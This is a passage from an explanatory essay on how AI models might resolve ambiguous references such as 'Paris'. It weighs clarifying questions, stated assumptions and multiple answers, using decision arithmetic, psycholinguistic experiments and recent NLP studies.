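Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether people weigh uncertainty and drawbacks in this way. In their first experiment, 125 people read scenarios in which someone asked a question such as "What drinks do you have?" Each scenario had two categories, such as cocktails and soft drinks, with either two or four options in each. A background story indicated either that customers were equally likely to want each category or that they almost certainly wanted a particular one. Participants could list everything, list only one of the two categories, or ask what the customer wanted.

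With the long menu, the odds of asking were about five times as high under high uncertainty as under low uncertainty. With the short menu, uncertainty made no reliable difference to asking because participants could easily recite all four drinks, and high uncertainty made them more likely to do so. When the menu was long and one category was almost certainly wanted, participants more often listed just that category. This condition is most like a request with a famous candidate, and it favoured answering over asking.

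Expected regret explains the pattern. In the researchers' model, a list of the right category is worth 1, a list of the wrong category is worth 0, and a full list is worth 1 minus the effort of giving it. The expected regret of the best answer is therefore the smaller of the chance that the more likely category is wrong and the effort of listing everything. From the participants' choices, Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated that chance at 0.49 under high uncertainty and 0.17 under low uncertainty, and the effort at 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one. The expected regret is therefore 0.32 for a long menu and an unpredictable customer, 0.17 for a long menu and a predictable customer, and 0.11 for a short menu with either customer.

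The model turns expected regret into a probability of asking:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (ExpRegret − c)))

The parameter c is the expected regret at which people ask half the time, and τ (tau) sets how sharply asking increases around that point. The best estimate of c was 0.18, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.30. Only the long menu with the unpredictable customer has an expected regret clearly above that estimate. The model fitted the choices significantly worse when it left out the effort of listing everything.

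Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary how burdensome it was to ask, so 0.18 can't be read as a measure of that burden. The curve is also shallow. With τ at its estimated value of 3.6, the formula gives about a one-in-three chance of asking even when expected regret is 0, and it seems unlikely that a third of bartenders would question a customer whose order was clear. Every scenario in this experiment involved some uncertainty, so the fitted curve is a poor guide to behaviour near certainty, where requests that point to the most famous referents fall.

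The second experiment tested directives. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 120 people to imagine, for example, that a friend in a small kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets tells them to get a pot from "the cabinet". Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to open a particular cabinet, ask which one, or respond in some other way. Mistakes were trivial in some scenarios, like opening the wrong cabinet, and serious in others, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Other directives left open how or when to do something, rather than which thing the speaker meant.

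Ratings for asking were about 20 points higher with a little uncertainty than with none, but they rose no further with more. The pattern was clearest for uncertainty about reference. Ratings for acting immediately fell by about 26 points with a little uncertainty and by another 8 with more. When a mistake would be serious, ratings for asking were about 4 points higher and ratings for acting about 7 points lower.

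Tsvilodub and colleagues think the flat ratings fit a threshold process in which any uncertainty leads people to consider a question. The ratings are good evidence that people are willing to ask about a reference, but they don't imply that people would ask which Paris is meant. Nothing in the kitchen makes one cabinet more likely than another, so a guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two thirds of the time with three. Both error rates could be well above a person's threshold, in which case adding a third cabinet would make no difference. Testing a dominant candidate would have required a kitchen where the pots are nearly always in the same cabinet.

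More surprisingly, the consequences of a wrong guess had little effect. Opening the wrong cabinet takes about as long as asking, so by the model's calculation there was little reason to ask, yet participants were still much more inclined to ask than when there was only one cabinet. People may dislike guessing for reasons the model leaves out, or they may be more careful in imagined kitchens than in real ones.

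### Assistants that weigh the cost of a question

Language models can make similar calculations before they reply. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a model assign probabilities to what the user might want, simulate the answers to possible questions, and ask only if the expected improvement was greater than the penalty for asking. One test combined guessing an animal, where success was worth 1, with diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10, the same ratio as in the hotel example. A question carried the same penalty in both tasks.

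Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one set of tests, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by never asking. The model kept asking when it would have done better to stop. Asking also helps more in these games than it does with a request about Paris, since a player who has to pick one of 100 animals with no clues will almost always be wrong.

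Results from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) support asking selectively. The paper describes an assistant that planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When the assistant had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of its users' preferences, about six points more than an assistant that always asked. Without those examples, it did about as well as the assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

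Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also point out that an assistant can learn from a wrong answer if the user corrects it. When they let simulated users do this in a question-answering task, their method asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections. This is because every user who is asked a question has to answer it, while only those the assistant misunderstood have to correct it. If the penalty is 0.15 for a question and 0.3 for a correction, and the assistant is right 90% of the time, the average penalty from corrections is only 0.03 per user.

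This is a serious limit on the case for asking, but it assumes that the user notices the mistake in time. Suppose the loss from a mistake is 0.3 if the user catches it and 10 if they don't, and that the assistant's guess is still right 90% of the time. If users catch 95% of mistakes, the expected loss from answering is 0.1 × (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 10), or about 0.08, and the assistant should answer. If they catch only 80%, the expected loss is about 0.22 and it should ask. Stating the assumption makes mistakes easier to catch, but that doesn't help if the assistant has already made a non-refundable booking.

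### Questions about the obvious

Asking can itself be uncooperative, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain why listeners hesitate to do it. When a speaker uses a plain phrase with no sign of doubt, a listener who rejects it implies that the speaker chose badly. The listener also makes the conversation longer and risks looking incompetent if the phrase should have been enough. For these reasons, people sometimes pretend to understand. The design assumption makes the problem worse, because a user who wrote "Paris" expected the word to be sufficient and was usually right. Asking "Which Paris?" suggests the assistant lacks knowledge almost everyone shares.

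The threshold already rules out most questions about obvious referents. If 999 out of 1,000 people who mention Neymar mean the footballer, asking which Neymar is worthwhile only when a mistake would be more than a thousand times as bad as the inconvenience of being asked. In an ordinary request for facts about Neymar, a mistake is nowhere near that serious.

The calculation can also include the user's annoyance at being asked. Horvitz's equations allow the penalty for asking to depend on what the user wanted, and the question most irritates users who meant the obvious referent. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for these users and 0.15 for everyone else. At a probability of 0.9, the average penalty is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.465, about three times the earlier figure. The assistant should now ask only if a mistake would lose more than 4.65, up from 1.5, so it should answer directly in some intermediate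 cases where it would previously have asked. It should still ask about the non-refundable room, where the expected regret is still 1, more than the 0.465 penalty.

The wording of the question also affects how much effort it takes to answer. In the figure-matching experiment, listeners who were unsure usually named the part they doubted, as in "Putting a shoe on?", or offered their own description for the speaker to confirm, rather than just saying "What?" An assistant can do the same by writing, "This room in Paris, France, is non-refundable. Shall I book it?" A user who meant the capital can see that the assistant understood and only has to say yes, while a user who meant Paris, Texas, finds out before paying. Travel agents also check the destination before taking payment, and few customers are offended.

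## The case for covering several candidates

Asking which Paris a user means takes up every user's time, including the nine in ten who meant the French capital. An assistant that covers several candidates gives everyone an answer straight away. It can plan trips to both Paris, France, and Paris, Texas, in one reply. It can also plan for France, state that assumption and offer Texas as an alternative, or vary its answer from one reply to the next, planning for Texas about as often as users mean Texas. When one candidate is famous, stating the assumption is usually the least trouble for users, but a short list is sometimes better, and variation suits people who have no particular referent in mind.

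### Every reading in one reply

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) introduced a research task in which a system must find every plausible answer to a question and rewrite the question for each answer, changing as little as possible. For example, a question about Clay Matthews's career sacks could refer to either of two American football players, so the correct output gives 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr. and 91.5 for Clay Matthews III. Min and colleagues preferred this to asking clarifying questions because it gives users a complete answer immediately.

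The 14,042 questions in AmbigQA came from real Google searches. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for all the answers and found more than one for over half of the questions in the development and test sets. In a sample of 100, 23% involved an ambiguous reference to a person or thing, such as the name Clay Matthews. The answers to others depended on details such as whether a television couple's informal wedding counts as their wedding.

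Many of these ambiguities became apparent only after research, which is a good argument for covering several readings. A user who has heard of only one Clay Matthews has no reason to say which one they mean, and might be puzzled if an assistant asked. An assistant that gives both players' totals answers the question and tells the user about the other player.

However, Min and colleagues asked for "equally plausible" answers, and a famous candidate is more plausible than its rivals. They examined 15 cases where their system gave only one of several correct answers. In four, it had arguably given the most likely one, as when a question could be about a song's well-known performer or its little-known writer. In the other 11, they found it hard to argue for one answer over the rest. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many questions in the collection have no dominant reading, which is where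 a list helps most. Lee and colleagues (2023) drew the opposite lesson from the same collection in *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*. They wrote clarifying questions for 5,653 of its ambiguous questions, so that a system could find out which reading the user wanted and answer only that one.

The best system in *AmbigQA* found only about a quarter of the answers to questions that had several. In *Reasoning About Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) did much better by training a small language model to reply with up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. In one of their examples, a passage about the singer Hilary Duff mentions her husband and son, and the user asks, "What is his name?" The model replies that the husband's name is Mike Comrie and the son's is Luca.

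They trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts each question many times and learns from the score each attempt receives. The score depends on whether the question is ambiguous. In simplified form:

Ambiguous question: score = correct answers found / correct answers that exist

Clear question: score = correct answers found / answers given

A reply that names only Luca scores 1/2, and one that names both people scores 1. On a clear question, the correct answer scores 1 alone and 1/2 with an unnecessary alternative. The model therefore learns to list alternatives for ambiguous questions and leave them out for clear ones. It doesn't need examples of well-written interpretations, because the score depends only on the answers.

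Saparina and Lapata trained a model to list interpretations of ambiguous questions and answer each one. The trained model found every correct answer to 61% of ambiguous questions about passages, up from 46% when they only prompted it to list interpretations. For questions about databases, the figure rose from 4% to 74%. Models nearly 60 times as large, with the same prompting and no extra training, reached at most 50% on passages and 18% on databases. The trained model also found every answer to 49% of the ambiguous questions in a second database collection that it hadn't trained on. Three people checked 172 of its interpretations and judged that about nine in ten matched their answers.

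The scoring rule's drawback for requests with a famous candidate is that it counts every correct answer equally, however few people mean it. Suppose 95% of users who ask where Michael Jordan studied mean the basketball player. A reply about him alone satisfies 95% of them but scores only 1/2 if the researcher of the same name also counts as a correct reading. A model trained with this rule has no incentive to consider how likely each reading is, or to put the most likely one first.

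### Long replies and buried answers

The main objection to lists is that they are long and bury the likely answer. In *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025) compare lists with clarifying questions and with silently rewriting the user's request. They consider lists safer than silent rewriting because the user can see the other readings, but warn that very long answers are sometimes unwelcome. How much the length matters depends on the request. Saying where two Michael Jordans studied takes one sentence, but giving two three-day itineraries doubles the length of the reply, and nearly every reader will find one of them useless.

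Models may also list alternatives when nobody needs them. On clear questions about passages, Saparina and Lapata's model usually included the right answer, but only 41% of the answers it gave were correct. On clear database questions, 75% were correct. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving extra readings is better than silently committing to the wrong one. That argument is persuasive for a question about a drug whose name resembles another's, but much less so for a question about museums.

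Training a model to give several answers can make its first answer worse. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest three diagnoses for a patient in one reply. They compared it with a model trained to give one diagnosis, which they ran three times. The single reply contained 0.79 correct diagnoses on average, against 0.62 for the three separate replies together, and used 57% as much text. But its first diagnosis was correct 42% of the time, against 50% for the model trained to give one.

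That loss would matter a great deal for a famous candidate, since most users want only the first answer, but it isn't inevitable. On general-knowledge questions with some of the supporting text removed, the first answer was correct 19% of the time under either kind of training, and on programming tasks its accuracy rose from 29% to 49%. Puri and colleagues also trained a version that attaches a probability to each answer, such as 0.40 for tuberculosis and 0.30 each for pneumonia and bronchitis. If accurate, these probabilities help readers see which answer to take most seriously.

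### One answer and a note

When several Wikipedia articles could have the same title, editors follow a disambiguation guideline that gives the plain title to the primary topic, if there is one. One test for a primary topic is whether readers who search for the term are much more likely to want it than any other single topic, and "more likely than all the other topics combined". A note at the top of the article, called a hatnote, then directs readers to the other meanings. The page called "Rice", for instance, is about the grain and links to a list of other uses. "Mercury" has no primary topic, so it leads to a page where readers choose between the planet, the element, the Roman god and others, much as they would if asked a clarifying question.

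An assistant can do the same by heading its reply "Three days in Paris, France" and adding, "If you meant Paris, Texas, I can plan that instead." Under the guideline, a hatnote links straight to the other meaning if there is only one, which saves readers a step, and to a separate list if naming all the others would take much more than a line. An assistant doesn't need to name every Paris either. It can name the most likely alternative or invite the user to correct it.

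Editors also warn each other against choosing whatever comes to mind first. An American might think of Birmingham, Alabama, but the English city has the plain title, partly because many more people read its article. Editors can check their impressions against page-view records. But Wikipedia shows every reader the same page, so editors have to choose for a general audience. An assistant that knows its user lives in Alabama can answer about the Alabama city and mention the English one in the note.

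A recent experiment with database questions supports this design. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) studied models that turn everyday questions into database queries. A user might ask for the average rental price per day of two films, one costing $6 for two days and the other $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental length gives $1.50. Xu and colleagues built a system that first decides whether a question has more than one reading. If it does, the system works out each answer separately, then shows one as the main answer and the rest as alternatives.

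In simulated conversations, users of a system that covered several candidates in its answer took 35 to 41 fewer turns per 100 requests than users of a system that asked clarifying questions. They also took 15 to 22 fewer turns than users who received one answer with its interpretation stated, because a user who meant a different reading already had the answer.

The simulated users always recognised the reading they meant, but real users may not. Xu and colleagues also wrote many of the test requests so that a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. When one candidate is famous, the main answer would be right more often, so showing the alternatives would save fewer turns.

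Current models often don't state their assumptions even when told to. Xu and colleagues instructed four recent Claude and GPT models to mention any important assumption that the request didn't settle, but the models pointed out the open choice in only 38% to 70% of the tests. When they did state an interpretation, it matched their calculation at least 99% of the time, so users can generally believe these statements.

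### The arithmetic of a stated assumption

The hotel example shows how much a stated assumption can save. There, the French capital had a probability of 0.9, a question cost 0.15 and a silent wrong answer cost 1. If the reply is headed "Hotels in Paris, France", a user who meant Texas can stop at the heading and correct the assistant, at a cost of perhaps 0.4. The average cost per user is then

(1 − 0.9) × 0.4 = 0.04

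This is less than the 0.10 for a silent answer and about a quarter of the figure for asking. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

| Probability of the leading candidate | Silent answer | Stated assumption | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.15 |

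If a model states its assumption, the probability it needs to answer without asking a clarifying question drops from 0.85 to 0.625. Wikipedia's usage test requires a primary topic to be more likely to be the one a reader wants than all other topics combined, a probability above 0.5. This threshold can be low because a reader who lands on the wrong article can reach the right one in a click or two.

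The same arithmetic applies to answering for both candidates in full. Every user has to spend time reading or skipping the second answer. If that counts as a loss of 0.1, as it might for another list of hotels, covering both is better than stating an assumption only when the leading candidate's probability is below 0.75. If the second answer is a single clause, with a loss of 0.02, covering both is better up to 0.95. An assistant could therefore reasonably say where both Michael Jordans studied but write only one itinerary for Paris.

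Pointers to alternatives also take a little time to read. In the Neymar example, a note about other people with that name could reduce the harm from a mistake from 1 to 0.4, but only for one user in 1,000. The average reduction is 0.0006 per user, which is probably less than the trouble of reading the note. Naming the candidate in a heading adds almost no reading time, so an assistant can do that even when it leaves out the pointer.

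A stated assumption doesn't help if the user can't undo the mistake. For the non-refundable room, the message "Booked in Paris, France" arrives too late, and the expected cost is still 1. The problem is milder for long tasks, but an agent that spends an hour researching the wrong Bernoulli and names him only in its final report has still wasted the hour. It should state which Bernoulli it means before it starts, and if the work will take a lot of time or money, it should ask the user to confirm and wait for an answer.

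Some users won't read the stated assumption, so mistakes can still go unnoticed. If an unnoticed mistake carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty per user never exceeds 0.10, so stating the assumption is better than asking even if nobody reads it. If the penalty is 10, perhaps because the user pays for a room from the wrong list, asking is better when more than about 11% of misunderstood users overlook the statement. Putting the assumption in a heading is therefore safer than putting it at the end, which many people may never reach.

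Asking a clarifying question can also make users less attentive. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, which asked some of them clarifying questions first. Those people felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke requirements they had explicitly set. A user who has been asked which Paris they mean may therefore be less likely to notice that the hotel is over budget. The study didn't test stated assumptions, so it doesn't show how many people would overlook one.

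### Variation across replies

Saparina and Lapata contrast two kinds of pluralism. In Overton pluralism, a single reply presents several reasonable answers, as their model's replies do. In distributional pluralism, each reply may give only one answer, but over many replies each answer appears about as often as it does in some population. If 90% of users who write "Paris" mean the capital and 10% mean the Texas town, a distributionally pluralistic model would answer about the Texas town 10% of the time.

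Covering several candidates is useful when someone wants a realistic mixture. A company testing its travel website might ask a model to invent 1,000 customers who search for "Paris". If every invented customer wanted the French capital, the company would not learn how the site handles people looking for Paris, Texas. Variety is also valuable in creative work. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on the diversity of model outputs, lists creative writing and brainstorming among the tasks where users want differences within a reply and between replies.

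A request for ideas differs from a request about Paris because the user usually has no single answer in mind. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* distinguishes clear questions that have an unlimited range of good answers from ambiguous questions. Someone naming a kitten may be happy with any of a hundred suggestions, but an itinerary for Paris, France, is no use to someone who wants one for Paris, Texas.

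Current models are also poor at reproducing the mixture. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh compared with records of what people say. The models also tended to drop answers that people commonly give second, such as orange for a fruit. Naming a fruit isn't the same as interpreting a request, but a model with this habit would probably answer about Texas less often than users mean it.

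Researchers disagree about how far this sameness extends to longer replies. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) collected replies to 100 open-ended requests. Even with a sampling setting designed to increase variety, 81% of pairs of replies from the same model scored above 0.7 on a measure of similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) objects that this threshold is too low, because replies to the same request that expressed different ideas already had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72. It still found real concentration, with 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time comparing it to a river. Most of the rarer comparisons came from replies that offered several metaphors. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so developers may be able to increase it without retraining a model.

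Varying answers in exact proportion to what users mean would do little for a user who wants one particular city. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users asking about Paris mean the French capital and 100 mean the Texas town. An assistant that always answers about the capital is right for 900 of them. One that answers about Texas a tenth of the time, at random, is right for 810 of the first group and 10 of the second, or 820 in all, so 90 people lose a correct answer and only 10 gain one. Answering about the capital and stating that assumption would be fairer to the Texas group, because all 100 could quickly correct it and the other 900 would still get the right answer.

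Variation makes more sense when users see several results together, as they often do with images, but it is still better to plan the variety than to leave it to chance. If an assistant offers four draft itineraries and chooses the city for each independently, with a 10% chance of Texas, a user who wants Texas has a 34% chance of finding it. If the assistant sets aside one draft for Texas, every such user finds it, and those who want the capital still have three drafts.

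## How people resolve such references

The arguments for answering, asking and covering several candidates all depend on what people expect of each other. If listeners normally take an unclear reference to mean the famous candidate, users will expect an assistant to do the same and will word their requests accordingly. But if listeners normally ask, an assistant that guesses will seem careless. Psychologists have tested this with photographs of flowers and politicians, and with online games using coloured shapes. Most listeners favour whatever stands out, but many ask first when they can, and a small change in the speaker's wording can lead listeners to choose a less famous candidate.

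### Four flowers and two politicians

Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick published the experiments closest to the problem in 1983. *Changing Ideas about Reference*, Clark and Bangerter's 2004 history of research on reference, describes how a student named Sam approached people on the Stanford campus with a photograph of a garden containing four types of flower. He asked, "How would you describe the colour of this flower?" When the photograph showed one flower that stood out slightly, 55% of people described it immediately. Only 15% described a flower in a second version of the photograph, where none stood out. Everyone else asked a question such as "Which one?" or "This one?"

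The words fit all four flowers in both photographs, so the difference of 40 percentage points must come from salience. Even when one flower was salient, 45% of people asked which one was meant. That is probably near the upper end of how often people would ask when one candidate stands out, because the flower stood out only slightly and it takes a second to ask someone in front of you.

Another experiment tested fame instead of visual salience. Sam showed people a photograph in which Ronald Reagan, then president of the United States, and David Stockman, his budget director, were equally prominent. Clark and Murphy mention a separate survey in which people said they assumed that everyone knew of Reagan but not of Stockman. Sam asked some people, "You know who this man is, don't you?" Of these, 80% answered "Reagan" and the rest asked which man Sam meant. All the participants could identify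 both men afterward, so a failure to recognise Stockman doesn't explain the answers.

This is good evidence for answering about a famous candidate. It is a little surprising that one person in five asked, since the alternative to Stockman was the sitting president.

Sam asked other people, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?" Accounts of their answers differ. According to Clark and Bangerter, 20% said "Stockman", the rest asked which man Sam meant, and nobody said "Reagan". Clark and Murphy, writing in 1982 while the study was still in preparation, report that two out of 20 people took Sam to mean Reagan, and give "Yes, I believe that's Stockman" as an example of the others' answers. Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, gives no percentages for the published experiment but says that this question made people much more likely to choose Stockman.

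In all three accounts, the question turned people away from Reagan, although the photograph and the phrase "this man" stayed the same. The accounts don't settle whether most people then asked who was meant or chose Stockman. A hint against the famous candidate makes listeners check if most people asked, but is enough for them to settle on someone else if most chose Stockman. Clark and Bangerter's figures favour the view that most people asked, and they are more complete because they account for everyone who heard the question. Clark and Murphy may have been describing an unfinished sample.

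Either way, fame helped Reagan only when the question suggested that the man was well known. Requests to an assistant can contain similar hints. Suppose 95% of requests that mention Michael Jordan are about the basketball player, and a user writes, "Do you have anything at all on a Michael Jordan?" People seldom write that way about a celebrity. If the phrasing is 20 times as common in requests about the other Michael Jordans, the probability that the user means the basketball player falls from 0.95 to 0.49. For requests phrased this way, an assistant that considered only the name would confidently describe the wrong man about half the time.

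### Betting on shapes

Frank and Goodman tested their RSA model with simpler materials, which let them measure salience. Their participants saw a set of objects that differed in two respects, such as colour and shape. One group of 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for a particular object. Another group of 263 heard a single word, such as "blue", and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third group heard only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and their bets on the object served as the prior.

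The speakers' bets had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's predictions. The salience bets alone did not reliably predict what the listeners would choose. When Frank and Goodman combined salience with the model of the speaker, the combined model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the listeners' bets, or 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0% or 100%.

For example, suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". Someone who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so "blue" suggests the blue square. In Frank and Goodman's model, a speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, and one who means the circle says it a third of the time. If the objects are equally salient, the listener should give the blue square a probability of 0.60. If the circle is twice as salient as the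 blue square, the square's probability falls to 0.43 and the circle becomes the better guess. The circle has to be only one and a half times as salient to cancel out what the speaker's choice of word suggests, and famous candidates are often more salient than their rivals by a much larger factor.

### How much salience explains

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, questioned whether Frank and Goodman's listeners had reasoned about the speaker at all. In about a third of the original items, the word fitted only one object. In another 40% or so, thinking about the speaker's alternatives couldn't help. Such reasoning could make a difference in only about a quarter of the items, so a model of it could correlate well with people's choices even if people never reasoned that way.

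Sikos and colleagues therefore compared the full RSA model with its literal listener, which uses only word meaning and salience. They ran three experiments with more than 5,600 participants. In the first, the literal listener's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.89, and the RSA model's at 0.87. In the conditions where the two models disagreed, the correlations were 0.84 for the literal listener and 0.69 for the RSA model.

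In some scenes, salience and reasoning about the speaker favored different objects. In one, the speaker said "blue" when there were two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and 79% of listeners chose the mitt, the odd one out. Reasoning about the speaker should have led them toward the boots, because a speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt". The table shows how often people chose the odd one out in scenes like this. The word fitted all three objects, so the literal listener's prediction is the salience figure. The RSA figures come from applying Frank and Goodman's formula to the same salience figures.

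| Scene and word | Salience (literal listener's prediction) | RSA prediction | Listeners' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blue boots and a blue mitt, "blue" (first experiment) | 69% | 58% | 79% |
| Two blue boots and a green boot, "boot" (first experiment) | 77% | 68% | 77% |
| Two blue boots and a blue mitt, "blue" (third experiment) | 80% | 71% | 73% |
| Two blue boots and a green boot, "boot" (third experiment) | 77% | 68% | 88% |

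The literal listener model's predictions are off by 7 percentage points on average, and the RSA model's by 13. Both models correctly predict that most people will choose the odd one out, but the RSA model does so only because salience outweighs its reasoning about the speaker.

The third experiment was meant to make people think harder. Participants read that a supervillain had planted a bomb in their city and that they had to work out which object a bomb-squad officer meant. They found this version more engaging, but they didn't reason noticeably more about the speaker's choice of words.

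Across the three experiments, Sikos and colleagues found evidence of such reasoning in only two of 24 conditions. In both, no object stood out and the speaker used a colour word. For instance, when the objects were a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, 64% of listeners in the second experiment and 61% in the third chose the blue boot on hearing "blue", as the RSA model predicts. "Boot" had no such effect. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun for an object, so an adjective on its own makes them stop and think.

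An earlier experiment by Qing and Franke, which Sikos and colleagues also discuss, supports RSA more strongly. Only 12% of people chose a green circle, the least salient of three objects, when the word gave no help. When the speaker said "green", 64% chose it over a green square that was more than twice as salient. Reasoning about the speaker can therefore overcome a moderate difference in salience, but it seems to do so unreliably.

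Given these results, the French capital is still the default reading of a request about Paris, but with less confidence. A literal listener who knows that 80% of users want the capital gives that reading a probability of 0.80, while a pragmatic listener would calculate 0.90. The earlier hotel example required at least 0.85 to answer without asking, so the literal listener should ask which Paris the user wants, and the pragmatic listener should answer.

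An assistant could still treat a missing "Texas" as evidence, even though the listeners largely failed to make this kind of inference. The case for doing so depends on how speakers behave, and the speakers in the first experiment behaved much as the model predicts. When they had to identify the blue mitt beside a blue boot and a green boot, 94% chose "mitt" over "blue". For the green boot, 90% chose "green" over "boot". The main doubt is whether this result carries over to typed requests, because these speakers chose between two single words, whereas a user who wants the Texas town has to think of adding a word and then type it.

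Sikos and colleagues also note that their measure of salience probably includes some reasoning about speakers, because participants imagined a partner saying something incomprehensible and then picked the object they thought the partner meant. They were judging what someone would be likely to mention, which is more useful to an assistant than what catches the eye. For a request that mentions Paris, the equivalent measure is the share of people making that request who mean the French capital. That share may be quite different for hotel bookings and for directions to a hardware store.

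### What the listener knows and what both people know

Clark and his colleagues used common ground to explain their results, arguing that people chose Reagan because they and Sam could both count on Reagan being the better known. Keysar objects that the experiment doesn't support this over a simpler explanation. Listeners personally know whatever is in common ground, so a listener who never considered the speaker's point of view would often make the same choice.

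Keysar asked a florist "How much is that flower?" while gesturing at an array of flowers, and the florist quoted the price of a striking Bird of Paradise. The florist may have reasoned that this flower would stand out to both of them, or may simply have noticed it first. Similarly, the Stanford participants may simply have matched "You know who this man is" to the face more familiar to them. They later rated Reagan as the man more familiar to Stanford students, which suggests they already held that belief, but they may not have used it when they answered.

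Keysar's remedy is to keep the listener's knowledge the same and vary only whether the speaker shares it. Suppose a Londoner who knows of the Birminghams in England and Alabama hears the name from a speaker with an English or an Alabama accent. If the accent changes which city the Londoner thinks of, the Londoner must be considering what the speaker knows.

Some experiments meet this standard. Keysar cites one by Gerrig and Littman, who asked Yale students to imagine someone saying "That game was a disaster" after a football game between Yale and Brown. The students were more confident that they understood the remark when it came from a friend than when it came from a stranger. *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience* (Kutlak, van Deemter and Mellish, 2016) describes another, in which a researcher named Kingsbury asked pedestrians in Boston for directions to a department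 store. The pedestrians gave longer and more detailed directions when he spoke with a rural Missouri accent, or claimed to be from out of town, than when he used a local accent and didn't say where he was from. They knew the way in every case and adjusted only to what they thought Kingsbury knew. But they were explaining something, and people may take less care when they interpret what others say.

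It hardly matters which explanation is right for two Stanford students, because each student's own knowledge is a good guide to the other's, but it matters more for AI models. If human listeners succeed by choosing the referent most familiar to them, that is because they mostly talk to people like themselves. A model that did the same would choose the referent most prominent in its training text, and its users may live in places or work in fields that the text seldom mentions. To default as safely as the students do, it would have to estimate what each user finds familiar.

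Speakers also misjudge their listeners. Kutlak and colleagues recount an experiment by Wu and Keysar in which people learned made-up names, such as "Abypit", for unfamiliar shapes and then described the shapes to a partner. They often used names the partner could not have known. If users do this, a bare name is weak evidence that they expect everyone to recognise it. But when Heller and colleagues re-examined the experiment, they found that speakers tended to use an unfamiliar name when the partner had enough other information to work out what it referred to. They concluded that the speakers were teaching their partners the names. A user who writes "Paris, the one near my sister's farm" also gives more than a name, so an assistant should not treat the request as if it contained only "Paris".

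### Estimating what strangers know

Kutlak and colleagues asked how someone could estimate what an unknown audience knows about famous people. They reasoned that the more often a community's documents mention a fact, the more likely its members are to know it. To test this, they counted the web pages Google returned for a person's name together with a fact about that person, and compared the counts with what people knew.

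In the main test, 61 English speakers from the United States and Britain judged true and false statements about ten historical figures. Everyone knew that Ernest Hemingway was a writer, 64% knew that he won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and 25% knew that he was born in Oak Park. Ranking the true statements by page count gave much the same order as ranking them by the share of people who knew them, with a correlation of 0.73. In an earlier study by Fussell and Krauss, people's estimates of what others knew had an average correlation of 0.67 with what others actually knew, although that study used a different type of correlation.

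A simple count can therefore be about as good as a person's intuition, but it can also mislead. In a pilot study, a Google search returned about 15 times as many pages linking Albert Einstein with being German as with inventing the theory of relativity, but 80% of participants knew about relativity and only 67% knew that he was German. Many people in the pilot were from India, and Kutlak and colleagues limited the main test to Americans and Britons because the test required knowledge of Western culture. The correlation of 0.73 therefore applies to people whose knowledge is well matched by English-language web pages, and would probably be lower for others.

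Kutlak and colleagues acknowledge that they tested what people know, but not whether people know that others know it too, which common ground also requires. The difference can affect which referent an assistant should assume by default because users choose their words based on what they expect the assistant to think of, as in the calculation for Paris.

They also built a program that used these estimates, along with measures of how unusual each fact was and how many facts to include, to describe famous people without naming them. Among readers who knew of the person, 47% identified the right one from descriptions by the better of the program's two versions, compared with 26% for a widely used older method and 82% for descriptions by a graduate student. Information about the audience therefore improved the program's descriptions, but they were still much less effective than those of a person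 who could look things up and judge what others would recognise.

### Measuring the favourite and allowing questions

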